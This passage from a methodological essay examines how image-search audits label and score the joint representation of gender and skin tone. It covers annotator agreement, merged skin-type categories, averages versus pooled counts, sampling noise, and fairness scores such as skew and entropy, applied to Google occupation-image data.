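But labels differed systematically between countries. In a smaller trial, professional photographers in India tended to place one subject at tones 3 to 5, while those in the United States placed the same subject at 5 to 7. The team, which included Monk and several Google employees, recommends ten answers per image instead of the usual three when the quality is poor or unknown, with two from each of five regions.

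An average error under one step is good enough for describing a large collection. It matters more when an audit sorts people into two groups, because an error of one step can put someone near the boundary in the wrong group.

The same labels can look poor or excellent depending on how agreement is measured. Matias and colleagues labelled 3,564 people on the Monk scale, following a ten-page protocol that forbade inferences from race or lighting. One expert labelled everyone, and two other people labelled a subset of 1,000. Annotators chose exactly the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one step of each other 88% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score on which 1 is perfect, was 0.935. The subset had 100 people from each of the ten tones, and this variety raises the score. Search results bunch at the lighter end, so the same annotators would probably score lower on them.

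People and software also disagree about skin tone. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) found discrepancies between computed Monk tones and the self-assessments of 45 people. It attributes them to human perception and adds that the scale's reference colours lack calibrated lighting.

Barrett and colleagues tested how the design of the task affects skin-tone ratings. They asked 165 people in the United States to rate six images each, and varied the scale (Fitzpatrick or Monk), its direction, and whether the image showed a whole face or mainly a patch of skin. Switching scales did not significantly change how much people agreed. Running the scale from dark to light instead of light to dark changed how certain people were of their ratings. People agreed more about faces than about patches of skin, but a face also gives clues about race, so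 some of that agreement may come from shared assumptions.

### The labels on the 2019 occupation images

Celis and Keswani used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to label about 9,600 images, 100 for each of 96 occupations. About 620 participants in the United States labelled around 50 images each, giving the gender and Fitzpatrick skin type of the main person. They could also answer "Not applicable" or "Cannot determine", because some images showed cartoons, hidden faces or several equally prominent people. Each image received three answers, and the majority answer became its label.

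To check agreement, they used Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of images on which two labellers agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most when one label dominates. Suppose two labellers each call 84% of people lighter-skinned, roughly the proportion in this dataset. They would agree on 73% of images by chance, so if they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) = 0.63.

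Celis and Keswani calculated kappa for every pair of participants with more than five images in common. The mean was 0.58, which they call moderate agreement, and the median was 0.62. Kappa is a very rough estimate for a pair with only six shared images, though averaging over many pairs helps. They report kappa only for the survey as a whole. Agreement was probably lower on skin tone than on gender, since about 61% of the images got a majority label of male or female but only about 40% got a majority skin type.

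Other raters have struggled with Fitzpatrick types too. In *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer, 2021), three people assigned types to nearly 2,000 mugshot-style photographs of African-American men. All three chose the same type for only about a third of the photographs, despite the controlled setting. Correcting the colours helped a little, but showing the raters example faces didn't. A majority vote would still have produced a label for about 95% of the photographs, but in most of those cases one of the three raters had chosen a different type.

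### What merging the types does

For their main results, Celis and Keswani merged types 1 to 3 into one group, which they call "fair", and types 4 to 6 into another, which they call "dark". Many more images then had a label:

| Share of all images | Majority for a single type | Majority after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned (types 1–3) | 34% | 52% |
| Darker-skinned (types 4–6) | 6% | 10% |
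| Total | 40% | 62% |

The additional 22 percentage points come from images whose labellers had not agreed on a type. An image rated 1, 2 and 3, for example, had no skin-tone label before merging but is unanimously lighter-skinned afterwards. An image rated 3, 4 and 6 becomes darker-skinned by two votes to one. More than a third of the final skin-tone labels come from images like these.

Much of the disagreement that merging skin types hides is harmless. Types 1 and 2 are hard to tell apart, for example, and confusing them doesn't affect a count of darker-skinned people. But merging leaves only two options, so three votes always produce a majority unless someone answers "Cannot determine" or "Not applicable". If three people picked types at random, at least two would choose the same type 44% of the time before merging and 100% of the time after. Without one of those two answers, a merged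 label is therefore no evidence that the labellers agreed. Reporting how many merged labels were unanimous would be more informative.

Merging also hides the mix within each group, so a page where every darker-skinned person is type 4 gets the same score as one that includes types 5 and 6. The practice is common even in careful work. Barrett and colleagues found only nine papers that fully documented their labelling, and four of those ended up with only a lighter and a darker group.

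### Where the line falls

The line doesn't have to run between types 3 and 4. This invented page of 50 people shows what happens when it moves:

| Type | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Men | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 25 |

| Line between types | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 9 | 11 | 0.72 |
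| 3 and 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.17 |

The people and their labels stay the same wherever the line between lighter and darker skin is drawn. With the lowest line, darker-skinned women are almost as common as darker-skinned men. With the highest, there is one darker-skinned woman on the page. Labellers who consistently choose a skin type one step too light or too dark have the same effect as moving the line.

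The choice of cut-off between lighter and darker skin also affects results in the real data. In the occupation images, type 3 was the majority label for 5% of the images, and types 4, 5 and 6 together for 6%. Counting type 3 as darker-skinned would nearly double the darker-skinned group. Readers can try other cut-offs if an audit publishes its counts for every type.

### Presented gender and its limits

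Celis and Keswani asked for the presented gender of the person in each image, with the options male, female and other. They argue that a person's true gender is often unknown and not relevant here. If everyone in the results for "CEO" looks like a man, the results do little to counter the stereotype, whatever those people's gender identities are.

*Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) lists several other image collections that record gender in different ways. Casual Conversations, a set of images of volunteers, labels self-identified gender as male, female, other or n/a. A subset of Google's Open Images labels perceived gender as predominantly masculine, predominantly feminine or unknown. Counts from the two aren't interchangeable, because a person's gender identity may differ from how strangers perceive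 it.

In the occupation images, 35% were labelled male and 26% female, and the rest were "Not applicable" or "Cannot determine". None were labelled "other". Non-binary people may still have appeared, because that label needed agreement from two of an image's three labellers, who could judge only from things like hair, clothing and facial features. Scores that use binary labels treat 25 women and 25 men on a page of 50 as perfect balance, which leaves no room for anyone else. Celis and Keswani cite a study by Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, which found that commercial face-analysis tools worked poorly for transgender people and could not recognise non-binary gender at all. Adding more categories would only partly help, because identity often isn't visible.

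A joint count can use only images labelled for both gender and skin tone, which made up 57% of the occupation dataset. The excluded images are unlikely to be a random sample. Helmets, masks and deep shadow hide both gender and skin tone, and they are more common in some jobs than others, as Kay and colleagues found with firefighters.

Mistakes in the two labels may also be linked. Random mistakes tend to pull the odds ratio towards 1 and make a lopsided page look more even, but linked mistakes can create a pattern that isn't in the photographs. Thong and colleagues found that software classifiers tend to rate people with lighter skin as more feminine. If crowd workers do the same, this could explain part of the link between lighter skin and feminine presentation in Gleason and colleagues' audit. There is a little evidence of the opposite effect. Cook and colleagues' volunteers rated women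 about 0.2 of a Monk step darker than men of equal measured lightness. Having different workers label each attribute would not solve the problem, because they would all still see the whole face.

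## Averages and standard deviations for each subgroup

The simplest way to score the joint mix of labeled images is to count each subgroup on a page and average the counts over many pages. Celis and Keswani did this for their Google images of 96 occupations, collected in December 2019. Their figures are easy to read, but several can mislead.

### What the 2019 labels add up to

Of all the images, 27% showed lighter-skinned men, 21% lighter-skinned women, 6% darker-skinned men and 3% darker-skinned women. These figures add up to 57% because only that share of the images had both a gender label and a skin-tone label.

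On these figures, women make up 21/48 of the lighter-skinned people, or 44%, but only 3/9 of the darker-skinned people, or 33%. Rounding could explain part of that gap, because 3 and 6 are such small numbers. The 3% could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, and the 6% from 5.5% to 6.5%, so women could make up between 28% and 39% of the darker-skinned people. The same calculation gives 43% to 45% for lighter-skinned people. The two ranges don't overlap, so women were scarcer among the darker-skinned people even allowing for rounding, by somewhere between 4 and 17 percentage points.

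The exact counts appear in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020), which reuses the dataset to test a method for selecting images:

| | Men | Women | No gender label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned | 568 | 318 | 106 | 992 |
| Lighter-skinned | 2,635 | 1,987 | 386 | 5,008 |
| No skin-tone label | 198 | 119 | 3,283 | 3,600 |
| Total | 3,401 | 2,424 | 3,775 | 9,600 |

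Women were 43.0% of the lighter-skinned people and 35.9% of the darker-skinned people, a gap of 7 points and an odds ratio of 0.74. If gender and skin tone had been independent, the 5,508 images with both labels would have included about 371 darker-skinned women instead of 318. The shortfall of 53 is roughly one image for every two of the 96 pages. This is small compared with the overall scarcity of darker-skinned people, who made up only 16% of the images with both labels.

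Missing labels probably don't explain the gap. Even if all 106 darker-skinned people without a gender label were women, women would make up 42.7% of that group, still just below their share among lighter-skinned people.

A harder problem is that these counts pool 96 occupations. If darker-skinned people appeared mostly on pages full of men, the pooled counts would show too few darker-skinned women even if gender and skin tone were independent on every page. Distinguishing this from a shortage within each page requires looking at the pages separately.

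Celis and Keswani report one such figure. For 35 of the 96 occupations, none of the top 100 images was labeled as showing a darker-skinned person of the anti-stereotypical gender, meaning a woman for the 52 occupations that employ mostly men and a man for the other 44.

### From counts to averages

For a query *i*, let *n<sub>i</sub>* be the number of images with both labels and *c<sub>ig</sub>* the number that show subgroup *g*. The subgroup's share of the page is

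$$s_{ig} = \frac{c_{ig}}{n_i}$$

With *Q* queries, the average share and its standard deviation (SD) are

$$\bar{s}_g = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} s_{ig} \qquad\qquad \text{SD}_g = \sqrt{\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\left(s_{ig}-\bar{s}_g\right)^2}$$

Some software divides by *Q* − 1 in the second formula, which with 96 queries changes the result by about half a percent.

This average weights every query equally, whereas a pooled share, like those in the table of counts, gives more weight to queries with more labelled images. The two can differ by several percentage points. Celis and Keswani put women at 45% of the 2019 results, up from 37% in 2013, but the pooled counts give 42% (2,424 of 5,825). One possible explanation is that 45% is an average over occupations and that pages with many women tended to have fewer labelled images.

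For the joint mix, Celis and Keswani report averages over the top 50 images, with the SD in brackets. They compare Google with QS-balanced, their own method, which favours images that resemble a small, deliberately diverse set of photographs:

| Subgroup | Google | QS-balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned, stereotypical gender | 0.60 (0.20) | 0.46 (0.14) |
| Lighter-skinned, anti-stereotypical gender | 0.24 (0.21) | 0.37 (0.14) |
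| Darker-skinned, stereotypical gender | 0.11 (0.08) | 0.09 (0.05) |
| Darker-skinned, anti-stereotypical gender | 0.05 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.05) |

Each column of averages adds up to 1, so these must be shares of the labelled images.

QS-balanced mostly changes which lighter-skinned people appear. Their anti-stereotypical share rises by 13 points and their stereotypical share falls by 14. The total share of darker-skinned people rises from 0.16 to 0.17. This group becomes almost evenly split, as its anti-stereotypical share rises from 0.05 to 0.08 and its stereotypical share falls from 0.11 to 0.09.

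The three-point rise is small but probably not due to which occupations happened to be on the list. The uncertainty of an average over 96 queries is roughly the SD divided by √96, which is 0.007 for Google's average of 0.05 and 0.005 for QS-balanced's average of 0.08. Rounding could have turned a two-point difference into three, but even two points is a little over twice the combined uncertainty. The one-point rise for darker-skinned people as a whole is within the uncertainty.

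The figures also depend on how many images are counted. Celis and Keswani found that the share of darker-skinned people in Google's results was higher on average in shorter lists than in the top 50, and varied more between occupations. An audit that counts the first 10 or 15 images therefore isn't directly comparable with one that counts 50.

Gleason and colleagues weighted each image by how often people click on its position, so their averages are closer to what users are likely to look at than to what the page contains.

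### Spread between pages and spread between subgroups

The SDs in brackets measure how much a subgroup's share varies from one query to the next. A small SD means the share is similar across pages, but the pages can still be unbalanced. For example, if a search engine returned 50 lighter-skinned people of the stereotypical gender for every occupation, all four SDs would be zero.

Celis and Keswani come close to confusing spread with imbalance. The SD for the total share of darker-skinned people is 0.09 for Google and 0.05 for QS-balanced, which they take to mean that results are "relatively more unbalanced for Google". The figures directly show that darker-skinned people are scarce under both, and that their share varies less under QS-balanced.

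Another SD can be calculated from the same table, by asking how far the four averages are from each other:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{g}\left(\bar{s}_g - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2}$$

*D* is 0 when all four subgroups average 25% and 0.43 when one subgroup fills every place. It is 0.21 for Google and 0.17 for QS-balanced. *D* measures balance against a standard of equal shares, but it describes the average page, which may not resemble any actual page.

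The two kinds of SD are connected. For each page, take the squared distance of the four shares from 25% and average it over the subgroups. Then average that over all the pages. The result is

$$D^2 + \frac{1}{4}\sum_g \text{SD}_g^2$$

For Google, this sum is 0.046 + 0.024, and its square root is 0.26. For QS-balanced, it is 0.028 + 0.011, with a square root of 0.20. So individual Google pages are typically further from equal shares (0.26) than their average is (0.21). This also supports part of Celis and Keswani's reading. When two sets of pages have about the same average, the pages in the set with the larger SD are, on the whole, further from any given target. But the SDs alone can't establish this, because it also depends on the averages.

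*D* has its own weakness, since it treats the subgroups as interchangeable. If QS-balanced had left the darker-skinned subgroups where Google had them, at 0.11 and 0.05, and only evened out the lighter-skinned ones to 0.47 and 0.37, *D* would still have fallen to 0.17. Nearly all the improvement in the score comes from the lighter-skinned subgroups, but a reader who saw only the score could easily credit it to darker-skinned women.

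### Coding by gender or by stereotype

Darker-skinned, anti-stereotypical people averaged 0.05 of Google's top 50 images, about the share we would expect if skin tone and anti-stereotypical gender were independent. Anti-stereotypical images of any skin tone averaged 0.30, and darker-skinned people of either gender averaged 0.16, which multiply to 0.048. On these averages, the joint share is low because both of the larger groups are small, so it is not evidence of a joint gap.

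This seems to contradict the counts by gender, where women were clearly scarcer among darker-skinned people. The two results can both be true because "anti-stereotypical" means women in some occupations and men in others. Two invented pages of 50 images show how:

| Query | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job employing mostly men | 1 | 14 | 9 | 26 |
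| Job employing mostly women | 5 | 30 | 5 | 10 |

On both pages, 30% of the people are anti-stereotypical and 20% are darker-skinned, so 6% would be both if the two traits were independent. One woman on the first page and five men on the second are both, which is also 6% of the 100 images. Together, the pages have 50 women and 20 darker-skinned people. If gender and skin tone were independent on each page, there would be three darker-skinned women on the first and seven on the second, but there are only six in total instead of ten. The shortage of darker-skinned women lowers the anti-stereotypical count on the first page, and the matching surplus of darker-skinned men raises it on the second, so the two deviations cancel in the average.

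Even without this problem, comparing an average with a product of averages is a loose test. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the anti-stereotypical share of page *i*, *d<sub>i</sub>* the darker-skinned share and *j<sub>i</sub>* the share who are both, then

$$\bar{j} = \bar{a}\,\bar{d} + \text{cov}(a,d) + \frac{1}{Q}\sum_i \left(j_i - a_i d_i\right)$$

The last term is the average departure from independence within pages. The middle term, the covariance, reflects whether pages with more anti-stereotypical people also have more darker-skinned people. Given Google's SDs of 0.22 and 0.09, the covariance could be as large as 0.02 in either direction, which is large relative to the average of 0.05. The two terms could cancel each other out.

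Celis and Keswani had a good reason to code images by whether they fit gender stereotypes. If they had counted only women, a page of female nurses would have offset a page of male plumbers, and the total would have looked balanced even though both pages were stereotypical. Counting anti-stereotypical images avoids this problem. It also measures how well results meet their goal of presenting images that counter gender stereotypes. By their figures, such images rose from 21% of Google's results in 2013 to 30% in 2019.

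The cost is that a general shortage of women can disappear from view, and in the QS-balanced results it largely does. Anti-stereotypical images average 0.45 there, close to half. Women average only 0.35. Since 52 of the occupations employ mostly men and 44 mostly women, these two averages are enough to find the share of women in each type of occupation. Call the shares *m* and *f*:

$$\frac{52m + 44f}{96} = 0.35 \qquad\qquad \frac{52m + 44(1-f)}{96} = 0.45$$

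The solution is *m* ≈ 0.32 and *f* ≈ 0.39, so QS-balanced shows about 32% women for male-dominated occupations and 39% for female-dominated ones. The same calculation for Google gives roughly a quarter and just under two thirds, respectively. Compared with Google, QS-balanced therefore shows a few more women for male-dominated occupations and many more men for female-dominated ones, and the additional men account for most of its gain in anti-stereotypical images.

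One comparison method is a more extreme case. It ignored the query and returned the same images for every occupation, so it could not respond to stereotypes about particular jobs. Its averages imply that about 30% of the people in those images were women, yet it scored 48% on anti-stereotypical images.

Reporting the four subgroups by gender, separately for male-dominated and female-dominated occupations, would avoid both kinds of cancellation. This would require eight averages instead of four.

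### Counting noise

A page of 50 images can hold only a few people from a small subgroup, so the subgroup's share would vary between pages even if nothing about the search engine did. If each of *n* images independently had probability *p* of showing the subgroup, the SD of its share would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a share of *p* = 0.05 among *n* = 50 images, the sampling noise is 0.031. But the table gives shares of labelled images only. If 57% of the top 50 have both labels, as in the dataset as a whole, *n* is about 29 and the noise is 0.040.

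| Results | Subgroup | Reported SD | Noise, *n* = 50 | Noise, *n* = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Lighter-skinned, stereotypical | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Google | Lighter-skinned, anti-stereotypical | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Google | Darker-skinned, stereotypical | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Google | Darker-skinned, anti-stereotypical | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| QS-balanced | Lighter-skinned, stereotypical | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
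| QS-balanced | Lighter-skinned, anti-stereotypical | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| QS-balanced | Darker-skinned, stereotypical | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| QS-balanced | Darker-skinned, anti-stereotypical | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

For lighter-skinned people, the spread is well above the noise in both sets of results, so occupations do differ in how many lighter-skinned women and men appear. For darker-skinned people under QS-balanced, noise alone could account for the whole SD of 0.05.

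Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, worked out how to take the noise off. They were studying how much a model's accuracy varies between groups of people, but the arithmetic is the same when the thing that varies is a subgroup's share and the groups are queries. On average, the variance in the data is the true variance plus the average sampling variance:

$$E[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

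Here *K* is the number of groups and *σ<sub>k</sub>* is the noise in the figure for group *k*. Subtracting the noise from Google's darker-skinned, anti-stereotypical SD leaves √(0.07² − 0.04²), or about 0.06, which is most of the original spread. For QS-balanced the remainder is zero, but because the reported 0.05 is rounded, true differences of about two points between occupations could remain.

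The correction can change conclusions. When Lum and colleagues applied a version of it to a standard income dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer did. They also warn against the common shortcut of putting error bars on a spread by resampling the data many times and recalculating the spread each time. Each resample adds noise, so the recalculated spread is too high unless the correction accounts for this too.

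Resampling causes fewer problems for averages. Gleason and colleagues drew their queries at random with replacement, recalculated the average, repeated this 1,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the margin of error. They resampled whole queries instead of images, which kept pictures from the same page together. The interval is useful because it shows how different the average might have been with another set of similar queries, which neither kind of SD does.

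The noise is probably somewhat larger than the table suggests because pages don't all have 29 labelled images. If half of them had 15 and half had 43, the average would still be 29, but the typical noise for a 5% subgroup would rise from 0.040 to 0.046, because noise would increase more on the pages with fewer labels than it would decrease on the others.

Noise is a much bigger problem for rates within a small subgroup, such as the share of darker-skinned people on a page who are women. A page with 29 labelled images and 16% darker-skinned people has only four or five of them to count. If 36% of darker-skinned people were women in the long run, the figure for a page with five of them would have an SD of about 0.21 from noise alone. On a page with no darker-skinned people, it would be undefined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*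 (2024) describes the same difficulty in testing models. The variance of a subgroup estimate typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples, and in a set of diabetes data almost half of the intersectional groups had fewer than 25. For a single page of search results, it is safer to report each subgroup's share of the page and calculate rates within subgroups only from the pooled counts.

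These comparisons treat search results as random draws, which they are not. An engine ranks images by relevance, and near-duplicates or several photographs from one website can make pages vary more than chance would. A selection method can also make them vary less, and QS-balanced may be an example. For darker-skinned people as a whole, random draws would give an SD of about 0.07, with *p* = 0.17 and the roughly 31 images per page that would have a skin-tone label. The actual SD was 0.05. QS-balanced picks equal numbers of images to match each photograph in its diverse set, and it can use pictures from other occupations, so its pages may well be more alike than random ones. It may also favour clear portraits, which are easier to label, in which case *n* was higher than 31 and the noise lower. If so, an SD of 0.05 could include some real differences between occupations. The comparison with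 noise is a reason not to read much into the 0.05, but it doesn't show that the occupations were the same.

### Pages that cancel each other out

Averages can also hide imbalances that have nothing to do with noise. Suppose two queries return the two extreme versions of the earlier 50-image page, in which either all the women are darker-skinned or none are:

| Query | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned men |
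|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Average share | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Every average is perfect and *D* is zero, but each page leaves out two of the four subgroups. Users see one page at a time, so they never see the balance that appears when the pages are averaged.

The SD over queries is 0.25 for every subgroup here, which suggests a problem but doesn't show what it is. A subgroup would have the same average and SD if it filled one page in ten and made up about 17% of each of the others, which would be a very different problem.

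In the real occupation data, opposite gender skews cancel on this scale when pooled. *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* lists 41 occupations whose images were at least 80% one gender. The majority were women in 12 of them, including nurse, receptionist and flight attendant, and men in the other 29, including plumber, butcher and chief executive. The pooled figure of 42% women is far from the share in any of these occupations.

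The joint results from other audits are open to the same doubt. Gleason and colleagues' graph of gender and skin tone combines Google and Bing and all types of query. Part of the link between lighter skin and feminine presentation could therefore come from differences between types of query, for example if lighter-skinned people were concentrated in the fashion results. Their other results make this less likely, because Gleason and colleagues could not distinguish the average skin tones of the different types of query.

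In *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023) argue against relying on averages to evaluate search and recommendation systems. Two systems with the same average can give users very different experiences, and the average may not match any user's experience. They want researchers to publish the whole distribution of results, or at least more statistics about it. For joint balance, reporting a few more statistics would help considerably.

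The number of pages with nobody from a subgroup is probably the most informative single addition to the averages and standard deviations. Celis and Keswani found no darker-skinned, anti-stereotypical people in 35 of 96 occupations, which is far more informative than the average of 0.05. If every occupation had the same 5% chance of showing such a person in each of 57 labelled images, only about five would have had none. Some occupations have fewer labelled images, which would produce more empty pages, but hardly 30 more, so the scarcity must be concentrated in certain occupations.

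A zero count should appear with the number of labelled images, because zeros are more likely when fewer images are labelled. With 29 labelled images per page instead of 57, chance alone would leave about 23% of pages without anyone from a subgroup with a 5% share.

When a quantity can't be negative, an SD larger than the average, as in 0.05 (0.07), is a sign of a lopsided distribution. For such data, *Common mistakes in biostatistics* recommends reporting the median and the interquartile range (the range that holds the middle half of the values) instead of the mean and SD. The published figures show that the lower quartile in the top-50 table is zero, because at least 36% of occupations had no darker-skinned, anti-stereotypical people in their top 100 results, and so none in their top 50. The other 61 occupations must then have averaged about 8% or more to bring the overall average up to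 5%. Reporting that more than a third of occupations had no such people and that the rest averaged about 8% would describe Google's results better than giving only the 5% average.

A study that compares two sets of results can show how many queries' result pages improved and by how much. Ekstrand and colleagues point to the helped-hurt histogram for this. For QS-balanced, it would show whether the rise from 0.05 to 0.08 came from small changes on most pages or large changes on a few, and how many pages lost darker-skinned people.

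The fullest option is to publish a table that gives, for each query, the number of labelled images and the count for each subgroup. With 96 occupations and four subgroups, the table fits on two or three printed pages, and readers can calculate any other score from it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, gives a download link for the occupation images and lists gender and skin tone among their labels, so other researchers could compile the table themselves. It would show how many of the 96 occupations had no darker-skinned women in their results, which the published averages don't show. The figure of 35 doesn't show this either, because for the female-dominated occupations it counts missing men.

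## Skew, entropy and other scores for the joint mix

Four subgroup averages are awkward to compare across a dozen retrieval methods, so researchers usually combine the shares into a single score. Every such score uses each subgroup's share of the labelled images, and most also use a reference distribution. The examples here use a reference of 25% for each subgroup unless stated otherwise.

The test data are Celis and Keswani's averages for Google and QS-balanced. The average share of lighter-skinned people of the stereotypical gender is 0.60 for Google and 0.46 for QS-balanced, and that of lighter-skinned people of the anti-stereotypical gender is 0.24 and 0.37. For darker-skinned people, the shares are 0.11 and 0.09 for the stereotypical gender, and 0.05 and 0.08 for the anti-stereotypical gender.

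### Skew

Skew compares one subgroup's share with its reference share. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, defined it for LinkedIn's rankings of job candidates:

$$\text{Skew}_g@k = \ln\frac{p_g}{d_g}$$

Here *p<sub>g</sub>* is the subgroup's share of the top *k* results and *d<sub>g</sub>* is its reference share. Skew is zero when the two match and negative when the subgroup's share is below its reference. Because of the logarithm, a share twice the reference and a share half the reference are equally far from zero, at 0.69 and −0.69.

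Papers don't always use the same logarithm to calculate skew. Geyik and colleagues give an example in which men fill 20 of the top 100 places and the reference count is 40. They report the skew as about −0.3, which is the base-10 value, although their formula specifies the natural logarithm.

MaxSkew is the highest skew of any subgroup and MinSkew is the lowest. Google's largest subgroup has 0.60/0.25 = 2.4 times its reference share, so Google's MaxSkew is ln 2.4, or 0.88. QS-balanced has a MaxSkew of 0.61. MinSkew is −1.61 for Google and −1.14 for QS-balanced. Geyik and colleagues note that the groups can be combinations of attributes, so the formulas work for joint balance without change.

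Papers on image retrieval often report MaxSkew alone, which is a poor choice for finding missing people. Compare two hypothetical pages of 50 images:

| Page | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | MaxSkew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.47 |
| D | 26 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.73 |

Page C has the better score even though it shows no darker-skinned women. MaxSkew depends only on the most over-represented subgroup, so a missing subgroup affects the score only through the places that other subgroups take instead. If the missing subgroup's reference share is *d*, MaxSkew must be at least −ln(1 − *d*). This minimum is 0.29 with four equal subgroups and 0.09 with twelve. For a subgroup with a 2% reference share, it is 0.02, which is too small to notice.

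*Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) drops the sign of each skew before taking the maximum. This gives 1.61 for Google and 1.14 for QS-balanced, and both figures now come from the scarcest subgroup. But the score is infinite for page C, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. More than a third of Google's pages lack at least one subgroup, so an average over all of them would be infinite too.

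Adding a small constant to every count makes the score finite, but the result depends heavily on the constant, as it does for differential fairness. It is simpler to report MaxSkew alongside the number of pages with an empty subgroup.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how evenly the results spread over all the subgroups. Dividing by its largest possible value gives normalised entropy, which runs from 0 (everyone belongs to one subgroup) to 1 (equal shares):

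$$E = -\frac{1}{\ln m}\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

The number of subgroups is *m*, and an empty subgroup adds nothing to the sum. Normalised entropy (*E*) is 0.75 for Google and 0.83 for QS-balanced. Raising *m* to the power *E* gives a figure that is easier to picture, the number of equal subgroups that would be as varied as the actual mix. This is 2.8 for Google and 3.1 for QS-balanced.

Entropy puts pages C and D in the more sensible order, at 0.76 and 0.88. Its weakness is that swapping the subgroups' shares doesn't change the score. If page C had no lighter-skinned men instead of no darker-skinned women, it could still score 0.76. An empty subgroup doesn't guarantee a low score either. A page split equally among three subgroups, with nobody from the fourth, scores 0.79, higher than Google's row, where all four appear.

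High values are also more forgiving than they look. With two groups, a 60–40 split scores 0.97, and even a 68–32 split scores 0.90.

Entropy does have one property that is useful for joint balance. The joint entropy, before normalising, equals the two single-attribute entropies added together, minus a quantity called mutual information:

$$H(\text{gender}, \text{tone}) = H(\text{gender}) + H(\text{tone}) - I(\text{gender}; \text{tone})$$

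Mutual information is zero when the attributes are independent, so the formula separates scarcity from association. On the earlier 50-image page with no darker-skinned women, each attribute has maximum entropy on its own, but the joint score is 0.5, and mutual information accounts for the whole shortfall. In Google's row, by contrast, the entropies are 0.60 for stereotypical versus anti-stereotypical gender and 0.44 for skin tone. Their sum, 1.04, equals the joint entropy to two decimal places, so nearly all the imbalance comes from the two separate shortages. This result describes only the averages, and coding by stereotype can still hide a shortage of darker-skinned women.

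Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, extends entropy to references other than equal shares:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_g p_g \ln\frac{p_g}{d_g}$$

KL divergence is zero when the results match the reference and grows as they differ more from it. It is 0.34 for Google and 0.24 for QS-balanced. With equal shares as the reference, KL divergence equals ln *m* × (1 − *E*), so reporting it alongside normalised entropy adds no information.

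The formula averages the subgroups' skews, weighting each by the subgroup's share of the results. As a subgroup becomes scarcer, its skew gets worse but has less influence on the average. In Google's row, the smallest subgroup has a skew of −1.61 but a weight of 0.05. Swapping the roles of results and reference would weight the subgroups by *d<sub>g</sub>* instead, giving 0.40 and 0.29, but the score would be infinite whenever a subgroup is missing from the results.

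The choice of reference can matter more than the choice of score. If the reference were 40% for each lighter-skinned subgroup and 10% for each darker-skinned one, MaxSkew would fall from 0.88 to 0.41 for Google and from 0.61 to 0.14 for QS-balanced, even though the pages would show the same people.

### Gaps between subgroups

A pairwise gap is the difference between two subgroups' shares. Ali and colleagues use the largest gap, which they calculate only from results that correctly match the query. The average gap includes every pair:

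$$\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{g<h} \left|p_g - p_h\right|$$

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this average to compare a classifier's accuracy across groups, but it works equally well for shares. Google's six gaps add up to 1.78, an average of 0.30. The average for QS-balanced is 0.24.

Gaps are easy to explain because they are in percentage points, but for the same reason a small subgroup can disappear almost unnoticed. The last column here shows what happens to each score if Google's smallest subgroup loses its 5% to the next smallest:

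| Score | Perfect balance | Google | QS-balanced | Google, smallest subgroup removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSkew | 0 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Largest absolute skew | 0 | 1.61 | 1.14 | infinite |
| Normalised entropy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Average pairwise gap | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Largest pairwise gap | 0 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

QS-balanced does better on all six scores, but most of them, like the standard deviation across subgroups, mainly reflect changes in the larger subgroups. If the method had evened out only the lighter-skinned subgroups, MaxSkew would still have improved to 0.63 and entropy to 0.80, while the largest absolute skew would have stayed at 1.61.

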